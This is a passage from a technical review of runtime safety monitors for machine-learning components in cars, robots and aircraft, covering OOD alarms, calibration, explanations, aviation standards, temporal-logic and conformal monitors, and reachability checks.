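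| The response | Situations that need different responses produce different alarms | Climb away |

The last test, whether an alarm helps the system choose the right response, is easy to overlook. Ferreira and colleagues describe an emergency braking system that should stop the car for a pedestrian but only slow it slightly for a moving vehicle. The right response also depends on why an input is unfamiliar. A backup camera can replace a faulty one, but it doesn't help with an overturned lorry. If an object belongs to a class the model never learned, the fallback shouldn't rely on a better prediction from that model. The same OOD alarm could go off in all of these cases.

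An operator needs this information within seconds, while an assessor, who judges whether the system is safe enough to use, needs evidence that the alarms mean what the designers claim. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) similarly distinguishes in its machine learning guidance between explanations for users, such as pilots and air traffic controllers, and those for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators.

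### What an ordinary OOD alarm implies

Suppose engineers sample 10,000 camera frames from many trips, and 5 percent of the frames are unfamiliar. Violations follow 1 percent of the unfamiliar frames and 0.05 percent of the familiar ones, so unfamiliar frames are 20 times as dangerous. The detector catches 95 percent of unfamiliar frames and raises false alarms on 5 percent of familiar ones. Within each group, its alarms are independent of violations. These illustrative figures give the following expected counts:

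| Frames | Number | Violations | Alarms | Alarms that precede a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 500 | 5.00 | 475 | 4.75 |
| Familiar | 9,500 | 4.75 | 475 | 0.24 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9.75 | 950 | 4.99 |

About 5 of the 950 alarms, or 0.5 percent, precede a violation. These violations make up about half of the total. Nearly all the other violations follow familiar frames that raised no alarm.

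Violations follow only about 0.05 percent of frames without an alarm, so the alarm signals a tenfold increase in risk. The risk is still small, however, and there are about 190 needless alarms for each useful one. Even a fallback that always works when needed would reduce violations only if it caused a violation in fewer than one in 190 needless uses.

Even a perfect OOD detector would predict violations with only 1 percent precision, since 5 of its 500 alarms would precede one. It would also miss every violation that follows a familiar frame. Dropping the assumption of independence changes little at this threshold, because the frames lead to fewer than ten violations in total. Even if an alarm preceded every one, only about 1 percent of the 950 alarms would be useful. Higher precision requires fewer alarms, concentrated on dangerous frames, so the score must be higher for dangerous frames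 than for merely strange ones.

### Why the score alone is not enough

OOD scores arguably lack this kind of interpretability because a detector computes them without using the safety property. It uses only the training data and the new input or the network's response to it. If engineers required a robot to stay at least 1 metre from walls instead of 0.3 metres, many more of its movements would be violations, but its OOD scores would stay the same.

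Scores based on a single image also don't depend on the vehicle's state. A foggy image gets the same score whether the car is parked or travelling at 30 metres per second. Detectors that monitor a robot's movements do include its state, but they measure how unusual a movement is and don't predict its consequences.

The score's units also make an alarm hard to interpret with respect to safety. A count of twelve activations outside their usual limits does not correspond to a probability of violation or a number of seconds until one. A conformal p-value only compares the input with familiar ones, but it is easier to misread because it looks like a probability of safety. A p-value of 0.02 does not mean that the chance of a violation is 98 percent.

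The rate at which unfamiliar inputs lead to violations varies with the kind of change, so the score doesn't reliably indicate danger, even indirectly. In the robot-arm study by Haider and colleagues, one detector was equally good at detecting a sphere and a sliding box, but the sliding box led to nearly twice as many safety-critical episodes.

Someone who has only the detector's score cannot tell which property is at risk, how likely a violation is or how much time is left. This would be true even if the score measured unfamiliarity perfectly, and scores taken from classifiers do not.

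Monitors that check a network's internal activations have the same problem. Dario and colleagues call rules on neuron values or layer activations "opaque and uninformative from a system safety perspective". A conventional monitor's rules come from a hazard analysis, so an assessor can trace each one to a safety objective, as with the factory robot's limit on braking distance. If a rule requires activation 212 to stay between 0.4 and 2.1 because it did so on the training images, there is no safety objective to trace it to.

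The argument applies only to the score by itself. Engineers might still be able to connect scores to violations by collecting more data.

### Calibrating scores against recorded violations

To calibrate a score, engineers run the system many times and record each score and whether a particular violation followed within, say, five seconds. They then group the records by score. If 3 percent of frames scoring between 0.8 and 0.9 preceded a violation, the monitor can display "3 percent within five seconds" for such frames. The alarm then gives the probability of violating a named property within a time limit, which is most of what the definition requires.

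This is a good answer to the argument in principle, but it can't make a score more informative than it already is. Let u(s) be the share of frames with score s that are unfamiliar. In the illustrative example, the calibrated risk is

P(violation | s) = 0.01 · u(s) + 0.0005 · (1 − u(s)).

This is always between 0.05 and 1 percent, so no score would justify a drastic response. The range can be wider if the score also rises with danger among unfamiliar inputs, as SelfOracle's did in simulated rain.

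Calibration also needs many violations. With about five among 950 alarms, a 95 percent confidence interval for the risk per alarm runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.2 percent. Estimating the risk to within about 20 percent would take about 100 violations, or 200,000 frames at the rates in the example. The aviation target is no more than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, so engineers can't wait for enough of them to occur. They have to use simulations or calibrate against a milder, more common violation, such as straying too far from the approach path.

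The fallback that an alarm triggers can distort records of alarms and safety violations. If an alarm makes a car brake and the braking prevents a collision, the recording shows an alarm with no violation. A monitor that worked well would then appear to raise mostly false alarms. Engineers therefore need runs with the fallback switched off, or a way to estimate what would have happened without it.

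A prediction can be perfectly calibrated overall but wrong for particular inputs, as Valentin shows with an example. Similarly, suppose that 5 percent of a car's alarms precede a violation, but the rate is 1 percent on motorways, where three quarters of the alarms occur, and 17 percent at junctions. Displaying 5 percent everywhere would greatly understate the danger at junctions. Valentin proposes repeating the calibration tests within groups of inputs that share a meaningful feature, which requires enough data for each group.

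A monitor can also be well calibrated without being useful. If it displayed a risk of 0.0975 percent on every frame in the illustrative example, it would be perfectly calibrated on average but would never distinguish a dangerous frame from a safe one.

A new kind of shift can make the calibration wrong without changing the scores. Suppose engineers have found that 0.5 percent of alarms precede a violation, as in the example, and the car then moves to a region with a condition they never recorded. The monitor would still display 0.5 percent. If the condition is a kind of fog, violations follow 20 percent of unfamiliar frames, and nothing else changes, the true figure is 10 percent. If it is a new colour of road paint and unfamiliar frames are no more dangerous than familiar ones, the true figure is 0.05 percent.

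A change in how often unfamiliar frames occur has less effect. If half of all frames were unfamiliar instead of 5 percent, the risk per alarm would rise from 0.5 percent to about 0.95 percent. The main uncertainty is how dangerous the new inputs are, and engineers can't determine that from records of earlier shifts. Dang and colleagues had a similar problem with alarm thresholds, because examples of other threats did not make up for missing examples of the actual one. Calibration is therefore most useful for changes that engineers can anticipate and reproduce, such as rain or a dirty lens. For something entirely new, the displayed probability is a guess based on different events.

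### Explaining why a detector raised an alarm

Some researchers try to make detectors more interpretable by explaining their decisions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) criticises many leading methods for rejecting inputs without giving a reason. Its own detector scores each input using its distance from counterfactuals, which are altered versions of the input that the classifier would label differently. The counterfactuals also serve as an explanation without extra computation. *STOOD-X methodology* (2025) combines a statistical test that assumes nothing about how the data are distributed with a second stage that adds explanations.

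These methods show what triggered an alarm, but an operator has to decide whether the system is still safe to use. A heat map, for example, highlights the parts of an image that contributed most to the alarm. If a landing camera records a brightly painted barn beside the runway, the heat map may correctly highlight the barn even though the landing system finds the runway without difficulty. If thin haze blurs the runway's far corners on another approach, the heat map might show only a faint effect spread across the whole image, even though the position estimate is wrong by hundreds of metres. Both heat maps could be accurate, even though the harmless alarm has the more striking one.

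Counterfactuals have a similar limitation. They can help an engineer understand where the classifier's boundaries between labels lie, but they contain no information about the vehicle's speed or its distance from an obstacle.

An older approach, used by Yang and colleagues in 2022, stores typical training images, called prototypes, and compares new inputs with them. An operator can look at the nearest prototype and judge how similar it is to the input. If the camera faces a snowy road and the nearest prototype is a sunny one, the operator can easily see why the alarm went off, but will find it harder to tell whether the car can still find its lane. Prototypes would be more informative about danger if each came with a record of what the vehicle did next and whether a violation followed, but this would be another form of calibration and would need the same data.

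*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* suggests using language models to explain OOD detections, partly because explanations can increase trust. A description such as "an overturned lorry is blocking both lanes" would be more useful to a driver than a heat map, since it identifies something the car might hit. But a language model that receives only the image has no access to the detector's calculation, so it may describe the lorry when the detector reacted to glare on the lens. Its description could also be wrong, and on a motorway even a few seconds' delay could make it useless.

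Greater trust is also a questionable goal. In a paper for a conference of civil aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warns that people may trust a system's outputs too much as well as too little. A fluent explanation could make a false alarm more convincing. A better test of an explanation would be whether people who receive it choose the right response more often than people who receive only the alarm.

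Explanations can still help with that choice. If a heat map covers the whole image evenly, the operator might suspect the camera or the weather and switch to another sensor. If it highlights a single object in the vehicle's path, slowing down makes more sense. Engineers can also use explanations after the event, when there is time to examine them. If many alarms involve wet tarmac, for example, they can collect more images of it and retrain the model.

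### Checking for features the task needs

The landing monitor in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* uses an explanation more closely related to the task, checking whether a network has detected the kind of features it uses to locate a runway. The network takes a 224-by-224-pixel image cropped around the runway and predicts the positions of four points, such as the runway's corners. It divides the image into 256 patches and represents each with 384 numbers.

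These numbers have no clear meaning individually, so the researchers used the K-SVD algorithm to find 512 recurring patterns in them, which they call *atoms*. A weighted sum of at most eight atoms approximates any patch's representation well.

Next, the researchers sorted the atoms into content and style. Their runway images came from four sources with visibly different styles, including a flight simulator and Bing Maps. For each atom, they measured the share of patches in which it was active in each source, then divided the standard deviation of the four shares by their mean. An atom active in 9, 10, 10 and 11 percent of patches has a ratio of 0.07, while one active in 2, 3, 5 and 30 percent has a ratio of 1.16. They classified atoms with ratios below the median as content. In the examples they inspected, content atoms responded to features such as runway edges and threshold markings, while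 style atoms responded to things like background texture.

The monitor estimates the probability that the network has found enough relevant structure:

p = σ(b + Σ_j β_j a_j), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here a_j is 1 if atom j is active and 0 otherwise. The researchers required b to be zero or negative and each weight β_j to be zero or positive. An image with no active relevant atoms therefore gets a probability of at most 0.5, and each active atom can raise it but not lower it. For example, if b is −2 and there are three relevant atoms with weights of 1.5, the probability is 0.12 with none of them active, 0.73 with two and 0.92 with all three.

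In one version, the fitted monitor used only 34 of the 512 atoms, 78 percent of which were content atoms. When it rejects an image, it can list the missing content atoms. Once an engineer has labelled the atoms, an alarm could indicate that the network has not found the runway's threshold markings. That is much easier to relate to a landing than an unusual set of activations, and is a plausible reason to climb away.

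The evidence for the monitor is more limited than its AUROC of 0.96 suggests. The test used cropped images, some containing the runway and others with all four of its corners outside the frame, so the monitor learned to recognise whether the runway was in the picture. Detecting that the network has misplaced the corner of a visible runway by three pixels is harder. It is also important, because errors of more than two pixels can shift the estimated position by hundreds of metres.

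Relying on content atoms did not guarantee accuracy either. The step that predicts the four positions placed about 82 percent of its weight on content atoms, and the network's median error was 1.9 pixels. A second network, trained without pretraining, placed 80 percent on them but had a median error of 3.2 pixels. The researchers also acknowledge that the sorting can fail if all four image sources share an irrelevant feature. If every image had a clear sky, for example, atoms that responded to clear skies would count as content.

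The monitor partly meets the definition of interpretability with respect to safety. It identifies what is missing, which helps in choosing a response. It does not estimate the chance of touching down outside the runway or the time left to prevent it. Its probability describes whether an image resembles the crops that contained a runway, in a test where the researchers chose the mix of crops.

### Whether a validated monitor has to be readable

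Engineers may doubt that alarms need to be interpretable. An automatic brake can act on a signal without an explanation, and tests can show how many collisions it prevents. If the results are good enough, it may not matter that nobody understands how the monitor works internally.

The runway monitors that Dario and colleagues tested support this objection, because they show that a readable alarm can be a poor indicator of danger. Their ODD monitor is the easiest to read, since it can show that the aircraft is, say, 4.6 degrees to the side of the runway when the limit is 4. Engineers can verify and certify rules of this kind. Yet its alarms on ordinary images were hardly more precise than random ones. The OMS monitor did clearly better, although it uses the opaque activations that Dario and colleagues warn about. They also note that leaving the ODD may reduce performance without necessarily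 causing a safety problem.

The objection is right that the calculation inside a monitor can remain opaque, since the definition concerns what someone can conclude from the alarm. A neural network that nobody understands would satisfy the definition if it reported a well-calibrated 12 percent risk of leaving the runway within five seconds and triggered a suitable response. The rule about the landing cone is clear but would not satisfy the definition.

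But a monitor has to be validated against the event it is meant to predict, under the conditions in which it will be used. Good results on an OOD benchmark show that a monitor can detect unfamiliar images, but they don't show whether it can predict collisions. Results may also not carry over to new conditions. Under severe noise, the outputs that the OMS monitor rejected were less likely to be wrong than those it accepted, and nothing in its alarms would have revealed this.

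Readable alarms help protect people against such failures. If a monitor reports missing threshold markings while the pilot can see them clearly, the pilot has a reason to suspect the network or the camera. This only works if somebody has time to look. When a brake must act within half a second, readability mainly helps the engineers and assessors who examine the recordings later.

### What standards ask of monitors

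Aviation guidance already covers several kinds of monitoring. The second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, published in 2024, sets out objectives for companies seeking approval, though EASA describes them as a first usable set and not as definitive guidance. The paper asks for systems that can:

- indicate how much confidence to place in the learned component's output
- check that inputs stay within the ODD, in both their range and their distribution
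- check that outputs stay within the specified performance limits
- check that confidence in the outputs stays within its specified level
- record the results of these checks.

An OOD detector could help with the check on the input distribution. None of these objectives requires an estimate of the probability that the aircraft will violate a safety property. The concept paper covers safety assessment separately, so a company could meet the monitoring objectives with alarms that flag unfamiliar inputs and still have to show elsewhere how those alarms relate to hazards.

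The data-recording requirements may be more useful for making that connection. EASA wants records detailed enough to establish the nature, time and severity of each deviation from expected behaviour, and to let investigators reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and follow trends over longer periods. Engineers could use such records to check how often an alarm preceded a violation, provided the records also showed whether the fallback had intervened.

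EASA proposes five attributes for explanations given to operators: understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity. A heat map could be understandable, timely and valid but still not be relevant, because it doesn't help a pilot decide whether to land. EASA also expects designers of systems that cooperate with people to balance operational needs against the effort of processing an explanation. That favours a short alarm during a landing and a fuller record afterwards.

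For road vehicles, ISO 21448 addresses hazards that arise when a function works as designed but is inadequate for the situation, and ISO/PAS 8800 addresses the safety of AI. *Goals, Methods and Metrics for Automated/Semi-Automated Runtime Monitoring of AI Systems* (2025), a specification from Germany's standards body, DIN, addresses declines in performance that no attacker has caused.

Aviation rules are still developing. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. In its 2026 conference paper, EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants how they have handled alerts, explanations and human override, and whether people can realistically play the role expected of them in abnormal operations. Hundreds of needless alarms for every useful one would be a reason to doubt that a pilot could.

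In June 2026, EASA also opened a consultation on a third issue of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to advanced automation. In some of these operations, the human user may be remote or absent. Nobody on board could then look at a heat map and decide what to do, so designers would have to specify in advance how the system responds to each alarm, and assessors would have to judge those choices before the aircraft flew.

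## Monitors that predict the violation of a stated safety property

A *property-directed monitor* raises an alarm when it predicts that the system will violate a named safety property within a stated time. Unlike an OOD score, its alarm identifies the requirement at risk and how soon the violation would happen. To build one, engineers have to write the property in a form a computer can check, choose a way to predict what the system will do next, and allow for errors in the prediction. Lin and colleagues built such a monitor for simulated cars and gave it each car's exact position, speed and heading. Other researchers predict violations from camera images, learn simple rules from recorded runs, or calculate which states make a violation unavoidable.

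### Writing the property as a formula

*Signal temporal logic* (STL) is a language for requirements on quantities that change over time, such as distances and speeds. Its formulas combine inequalities using "not", "and", and three operators for time. "Always" requires a condition to hold throughout an interval, and "eventually" requires it to hold at least once. "Until" requires one condition to hold up to the moment another becomes true. For example, a car might have to drive slowly until it is far enough from an obstacle.

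The requirement that a car stay more than 0.3 metres from every wall for the next five steps becomes

φ = □[1,5] (d > 0.3),

where □ means "always" and d is the distance to the nearest wall.

The robustness value ρ, which measured how close the cartpole came to a violation, exists for every such formula. Engineers calculate it from the formula's parts:

| Formula | Robustness value |
|---|---|
| f > 0 | f |
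| not φ | −ρ(φ) |
| φ₁ and φ₂ | The smaller of ρ(φ₁) and ρ(φ₂) |
| always φ | The smallest ρ(φ) in the interval |
| eventually φ | The largest ρ(φ) in the interval |
| φ₁ until φ₂ | For each moment, the smaller of ρ(φ₂) then and the lowest ρ(φ₁) so far; the largest of these results |

Suppose a drone must come within 1 metre of its landing pad at least once in the next five steps, and its distances from the pad will be 4, 3, 2, 0.8 and 1.5 metres. Subtracting each distance from 1 gives margins of −3, −2, −1, 0.2 and −0.5 metres. The margin for "eventually" is the largest of these, so the drone satisfies the requirement with 0.2 metres to spare.

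One objection to this approach is that a badly written property produces bad alarms. In one study, Lin and colleagues required a race car to stay more than 5.4 metres from every other vehicle, on a track with lanes 5 metres wide. Two cars side by side in the middle of their lanes are only 5 metres apart, so ordinary overtaking would count as a violation. The limit came from the reward used to train the driving policy. An assessor can at least find such a mistake by reading the formula.

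Writing the safety properties can also take considerable work. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) describes a project in which researchers wrote 43 safety properties for 31 Atari video games, which have far fewer hazards than a public road.

A more serious objection is that the monitor does not check for hazards that the formula leaves out. A monitor for distance to walls gives no warning if a wheel comes loose. Cheng et al. (2023) admit that a formal specification is usually incomplete, so engineers may formalise only some important aspects of safety. They can add properties as they discover new hazards, but not for hazards that nobody has thought of, and each added monitor brings its own errors. If ten monitors each fail to warn in 1 percent of cases, the chance that at least one of them fails can be as high as 10 percent.

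### From forecast to alarm

At each time step, the monitor that Lin and colleagues built does the following:

1. It records the system's last five states.
2. A neural network forecasts the next five.
3. The monitor computes the robustness value of the forecast, ρ̂.
4. It subtracts a safety margin, C.
5. It raises an alarm if the result is negative.

For example, suppose the forecast distances to the nearest wall are 1.2, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4 metres. The smallest is 0.4, so with a limit of 0.3 metres the robustness value is 0.1. The forecast satisfies the property, so a monitor without a margin would not raise an alarm. Subtracting a margin of 0.15 gives −0.05, which triggers the alarm.

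The margin allows for forecasts that are too optimistic. If the car in the example actually came within 0.28 metres of the wall, the true robustness value would be −0.02 and the forecast would have been 0.12 too high, which a margin of 0.15 covers. The margin only has to cover errors in this direction, because forecasts that are too pessimistic cause needless alarms but don't hide violations.

This design partly addresses the objection that violations are too rare to learn from, because the network learns to forecast motion, and ordinary driving provides examples of that. Engineers can also change the limit from 0.3 metres to 1 metre without retraining the network. But the forecast matters most just before a crash, when the car may be moving in ways that are rare in ordinary driving. When Lin and colleagues retrained their network for a car with a damaged sensor, they weighted runs that ended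 in a crash four times as heavily as other runs.

### Three ways to set the margin

The standard method uses the forecast's errors on held-out runs to set a conformal margin, as in the runway example. The guarantee requires new runs to be exchangeable with the held-out runs, so a damaged sensor can invalidate it.

*Robust conformal prediction* allows for a limited shift. Engineers choose a number ε and assume that the distribution of errors changes by at most ε. One measure of change is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference in the probability of any event between two distributions. If ε is 0.03, a margin that fails 7 percent of the time on the old data can fail at most 10 percent of the time on the new data. Engineers who can tolerate a failure rate of 10 percent therefore set the margin for 7 percent. If ε reaches 0.1, the margin must never fail on the old data, and the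 method is no longer useful. Larger shifts also require more data. With ε at 0.08, engineers must set the margin for 2 percent, which takes at least 49 held-out errors.

*Adaptive conformal prediction*, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, makes no assumption about the distribution. It widens the margin after the margin has failed and narrows it after it has held. The update rule is

δ_{t+1} = δ_t + γ(δ − e_t).

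Here δ is the failure rate the engineers will tolerate, and δ_t is the rate the monitor currently uses to choose its margin from recent errors. The term e_t is 1 if the latest known error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, and γ controls the speed of adjustment. Lin and colleagues used δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, so each failure lowers δ_t by 0.0045, which widens the margin, and each success raises δ_t by 0.0005. Nine successes cancel one failure, so δ_t stays level only if the margin fails one time in ten.

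| Margin | Assumption about new data | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Exchangeable with the held-out data | Covers the error with the chosen probability |
| Robust | Differs by no more than ε | Covers the error with the chosen probability |
| Adaptive | None | Covers the chosen share of errors in the long run |

Lin and colleagues measured how often the first two margins covered the error when the target was 90 percent. In their tests with a small simulated car, the standard margin covered the error 92 percent of the time in ordinary conditions but only 72 percent with heavy sensor noise. The robust margin's assumption failed in every test. Even in ordinary conditions, the estimated total variation distance was 0.14, more than the method can handle at this target.

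The robust margin covered only 41 percent of errors in those ordinary conditions, which is strange because a margin that allows for a shift should be at least as wide as one that doesn't, if both come from the same held-out errors. Allowing for too large a shift can't explain why the robust margin did worse than the standard one, so the comparison is weak evidence against the robust method.

Unlike the other two, the adaptive margin requires the monitor to find out whether each forecast was right, which for a five-step forecast means waiting five steps. The monitor also needs the true distance to the wall, which a real car can only estimate with its sensors. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) call monitoring particularly difficult when the ground truth is unavailable during operation, in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning Components*.

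Fallbacks distort this feedback, as they do the records used for calibration. If an alarm makes the car brake and the car stays farther from the wall than the network predicted, the monitor treats the margin as sufficient and narrows it.

### What the long-run bound promises

The guarantee for the adaptive margin follows from its update rule. Adding up the changes over T steps gives

average of e_t = δ + (δ₁ − δ_{T+1}) / (Tγ).

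The working rate δ_t can never fall below −γ. Once it reaches zero or less, the margin becomes infinite and cannot fail, so the rate rises again. If the rate starts at δ, the share of failures is therefore at most

δ + (δ + γ) / (Tγ),

which is 0.1 + 21/T with the settings that Lin and colleagues used.

Now suppose the monitor raises no alarm in all T steps. The forecast robustness value must then have exceeded the margin every time, so the system satisfied the property at every step where the margin covered the error. This gives a lower bound on the average safety of a run without alarms:

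0.9 − 21/T.

The bound is 0.795 after 200 steps and 0.89 after 2,100. Below 24 steps it is negative, so it promises nothing.

Because this is an average over time, it gives no assurance about any particular moment. A bound of 0.795 over 200 steps allows the property to fail at 41 steps, which could all be consecutive. A margin that held on the straights could fail at every corner without breaking the guarantee. In the simulations, the measured rates stayed within the theoretical bounds but dropped suddenly when the cars reached difficult places such as sharp corners. The bound rises only to 0.9 even over unlimited time, and a single violation can be a crash.

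The guarantee also does not limit false alarms. With a useless forecaster, the margin would keep widening until the alarm went off almost constantly. The bound on safety would then be uninformative, since it applies only to runs without alarms.

The margin also reacts slowly. If δ_t starts at 0.1, it takes 23 failures in a row to push it below zero. The margin widens gradually before that, as δ_t falls and larger errors enter the record, but a car heading for a wall may crash before the margin has widened much.

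### Two simulated cars

Lin and colleagues tested the whole method in two simulations. In the first, a small F1Tenth race car drove around a square of hallways 1.5 metres wide. A policy trained by reinforcement learning steered it using distances from 21 lidar rays. They removed some of the rays or added noise to them, and the safety property was the 0.3-metre limit. In the second, a policy trained on a two-lane track with one other vehicle was tested with up to five, and the safety property was the 5.4-metre limit.

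They also added *incremental learning*. The monitor saves the stretches of driving on which its forecast was badly wrong, and the researchers sort these into clusters and train a new forecaster for each cluster. During operation, the monitor picks the forecaster whose training data best match the car's recent motion. The original forecaster remains available because the retrained one was better at corners but worse on straights.

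Each cell gives recall, then precision.

| Condition | Forecast without margin | Standard margin | Adaptive margin | Adaptive margin, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five lidar rays missing | 0.48 / 1.00 | 0.56 / 0.85 | 0.56 / 0.92 | 0.94 / 0.76 |
| Heavy lidar noise | 0.79 / 0.97 | 0.90 / 0.79 | 0.96 / 0.61 | 0.98 / 0.79 |
| Five other vehicles | 0.82 / 0.71 | 0.90 / 0.67 | 0.97 / 0.54 | 0.98 / 0.59 |

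With five rays missing, the forecast without a margin raised almost no false alarms but missed more than half of the violations. The full method caught 94 percent of them, but about one in four of its alarms was false. It also increased the average lead time from 2.9 steps to 4.75, out of a possible five. With five other vehicles, the full method caught 98 percent of violations, but about two in five of its alarms were false.

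Most of the gain with missing rays came from retraining. The adaptive margin alone had a recall of 0.56, no better than the standard margin, perhaps partly because it reacts slowly. The monitor that reached 0.94 had already learned from the same kind of damage. All 200 runs with missing rays also began from the same position and heading, so the retrained forecaster was tested on drives much like those it had learned from. A car whose lidar failed in this way for the first time would have had the weaker monitor, without retraining. Lin and colleagues confirmed the theoretical bounds for that monitor but did not check them for the retrained one, which had the best recall.

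The studies also left out perception. The monitor received the exact state of the car and positions of walls and vehicles, so the missing rays affected the steering policy but not the monitor. On a real car, both might depend on the same lidar. Lin and colleagues assumed exact inputs in order to separate safety monitoring from problems such as object detection, but this removes the step where many of the errors in earlier sections arose.

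As with OOD detectors, precision would fall if violations were rarer than in the tests and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same. A property-directed monitor has an advantage here because its false alarms should become rarer on an open road, where the forecast robustness value stays far above the margin. The car studies don't measure the size of this effect. They also include no OOD detector for comparison, so the argument that predicting violations works better than detecting unfamiliar inputs rests on the cartpole experiment.

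### Predicting safety from images

Many robots cannot measure their state exactly, and a policy that turns pixels into commands never calculates that state. *How Safe Am I Given What I See?* (Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin, 2023) trained networks to estimate, from recent camera images, the probability that a system will be safe a fixed number of frames later. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) improved the networks and added a physical test with a donkey car, a small camera-driven vehicle that had to stay in the right-hand lane. In simulation, a racing car had to stay on the track and a cart had to keep its pole within 6 degrees of vertical.

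One study compared two designs. A direct predictor maps past images directly to a label of safe or unsafe. A forecasting predictor first compresses each image into a short list of numbers, forecasts how the list will change, and classifies the forecast as safe or unsafe.

In 2023, Mao and colleagues expected forecasting to outperform direct prediction over long horizons because it models how the system moves, but it deteriorated faster. In 2025, after adding newer network designs, they reported the opposite. The table compares a direct image network with the forecasting design that did best on the racing car. F1 counts correct predictions of safety as successes, and a missed violation is an unsafe outcome that the network predicted to be safe. All figures are percentages.

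| System and horizon | F1, direct | F1, forecasting | Missed violations, direct | Missed violations, forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car, 60 frames | 88.0 | 94.6 | 27.3 | 18.2 |
| Racing car, 180 frames | 73.8 | 79.0 | 54.1 | 35.7 |
| Donkey car, 30 frames | 89.0 | 88.2 | 26.4 | 32.1 |
| Donkey car, 90 frames | 77.2 | 77.2 | 42.8 | 41.9 |

One forecasting design clearly outperformed the direct image network on the simulated racing car, but the two performed about equally on the physical car. The other three forecasting designs did slightly or much worse than the direct network on the racing car at 180 frames, so the advantage depends on one architecture. None of these predictors is ready to be a vehicle's only safeguard, since even the better design missed more than a third of violations at the longest racing horizon.

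Mao and colleagues argue that predicting a probability makes more sense for such uncertain systems than predicting a yes or no. They calibrate these probabilities against recorded outcomes. For the direct network, this reduced the average calibration error from 14 percentage points to about 1 on the racing car at 180 frames, and from 28 points to 7 on the donkey car at 90 frames. A conformal calculation then bounds the remaining error, and the bound averages 9 points for the racing car and 6 for the donkey car. These bounds apply to the average of a group of predictions with similar probabilities, not to each prediction, and they require new runs to resemble the calibration runs. They can also be too wide to be useful. In results from 2023, the average interval width for one forecasting design on the racing car grew from 0.03 at 20 frames to 0.41 at 200.

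Violations are rare, which is a bigger problem here than for a monitor that forecasts known states, because these networks learn from labelled examples of safe and unsafe outcomes. Both papers used simulators partly because real-world data rarely contain violations. The racing car alone required 240,000 training samples. For the donkey car, people spent 5 to 10 hours labelling more than 10,000 images, and a new property would require new labels.

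Balancing the data can also make a monitor overstate risk in use. Mao and colleagues resampled their training and test data in 2023 so that half of the outcomes were unsafe. If a monitor that is well calibrated on such a mixture displays a 95 percent risk, but only one outcome in a thousand is unsafe on the road, the same evidence implies a risk of about 2 percent. Engineers therefore have to recalibrate the monitor for the rate of violations in use, which they may know only roughly.

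Forecast images also look different from real ones, which can cause errors in the network that checks them for violations. On the racing car, it missed 0.4 percent of violations in real images but 53 percent in distorted forecasts. Mao and colleagues reduced the second figure to 7 percent by adjusting the network to each image as it arrived. They made several altered copies of the image, for example by rotating or shifting it, and changed the network slightly so that its predictions for the copies became more confident and consistent. This method needs no labels, but consistent predictions can still be wrong. The gain was smaller for the cart and pole, where missed violations fell from 21.5 to 16.7 percent.

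These predictors also handle a narrower range of properties than signal temporal logic. They predict whether the system is safe at one moment, so they can't handle properties that use "until". The danger must also be visible, which rules out, for example, stress inside an aircraft's structure. Mao and colleagues tried to predict the time until the first violation, but the networks they used for this performed poorly. An engineer could instead run several predictors with different horizons.

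### Rules learned from recorded runs

Engineers can also build a monitor from readable rules about conditions the vehicle can measure, such as rain, speed and time of day. They run the vehicle in a simulator under many conditions, label each stretch by whether a violation followed, and fit a decision tree, which is a sequence of yes-or-no questions. One branch might raise an alarm if it is raining, the speed is above 15 metres per second and the next bend is tight. When the tree gets a case wrong in further tests, the engineers add that case to the data and refit the tree.

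Cluitmans's *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees* applies a variation of Torfah and colleagues' framework. The monitor should predict that the vehicle is about to leave its operational design domain (ODD), early enough to return it to a safe state. Cluitmans chose decision trees because they are easy to understand and quicker to train than neural networks.

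Here the ODD is the set of conditions in which the component doesn't endanger the system, and its boundary is learned from recorded outcomes. Engineers drew the runway system's landing cone in advance, by contrast, and it hardly predicted errors. A learned boundary should match the danger more closely if the danger depends on conditions the tree can use. A rule about rain and speed, for example, would not have flagged the error when a taxiing aircraft mistook a runway marking for the centreline.

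A readable rule can also suggest a response, which neither a robustness value nor a probability does. If the alarm depends on rain and speed, the car can respond by slowing down, since speed is the factor it controls.

Estimating such a tree's error rate to within one percentage point with 95 percent confidence takes about 18,400 independent runs, by a standard statistical bound (Hoeffding's inequality). That many runs is practical only in a simulator. Taking a majority vote of several trees can reduce errors. If three trees are each wrong 10 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8 percent of the time. But trees trained in the same simulator are likely to share some errors caused by its flaws, so the improvement would be smaller.

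### Reachability and shields

A monitor can forecast a violation too late to prevent it. The car from the first section travels at 20 metres per second and needs 40 metres to stop. At 20 steps a second, a five-step forecast covers a quarter of a second, or 5 metres of driving. If the property is that the car doesn't hit anything, and the margin is small, the alarm goes off about 5 metres from an obstacle. Könighofer and colleagues warn that monitors for physical systems must forecast far enough ahead to prevent unsafe behaviour, and that engineers may not know how far that is.

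Reachability-based monitors address this by calculating which states lead to a violation, however far in the future. One version of the calculation keeps the existing controller and finds the states from which it will eventually fail, as Chakraborty and Bansal did for the taxiing aircraft. The other assumes the best possible control and finds the states from which nothing can prevent a violation. For the car, these are the states in which the distance to the obstacle is less than v²/(2a), where v is its speed and a its maximum braking. If the brakes take a quarter of a second to respond, the alarm has to come when the car is still 45 metres from the obstacle.

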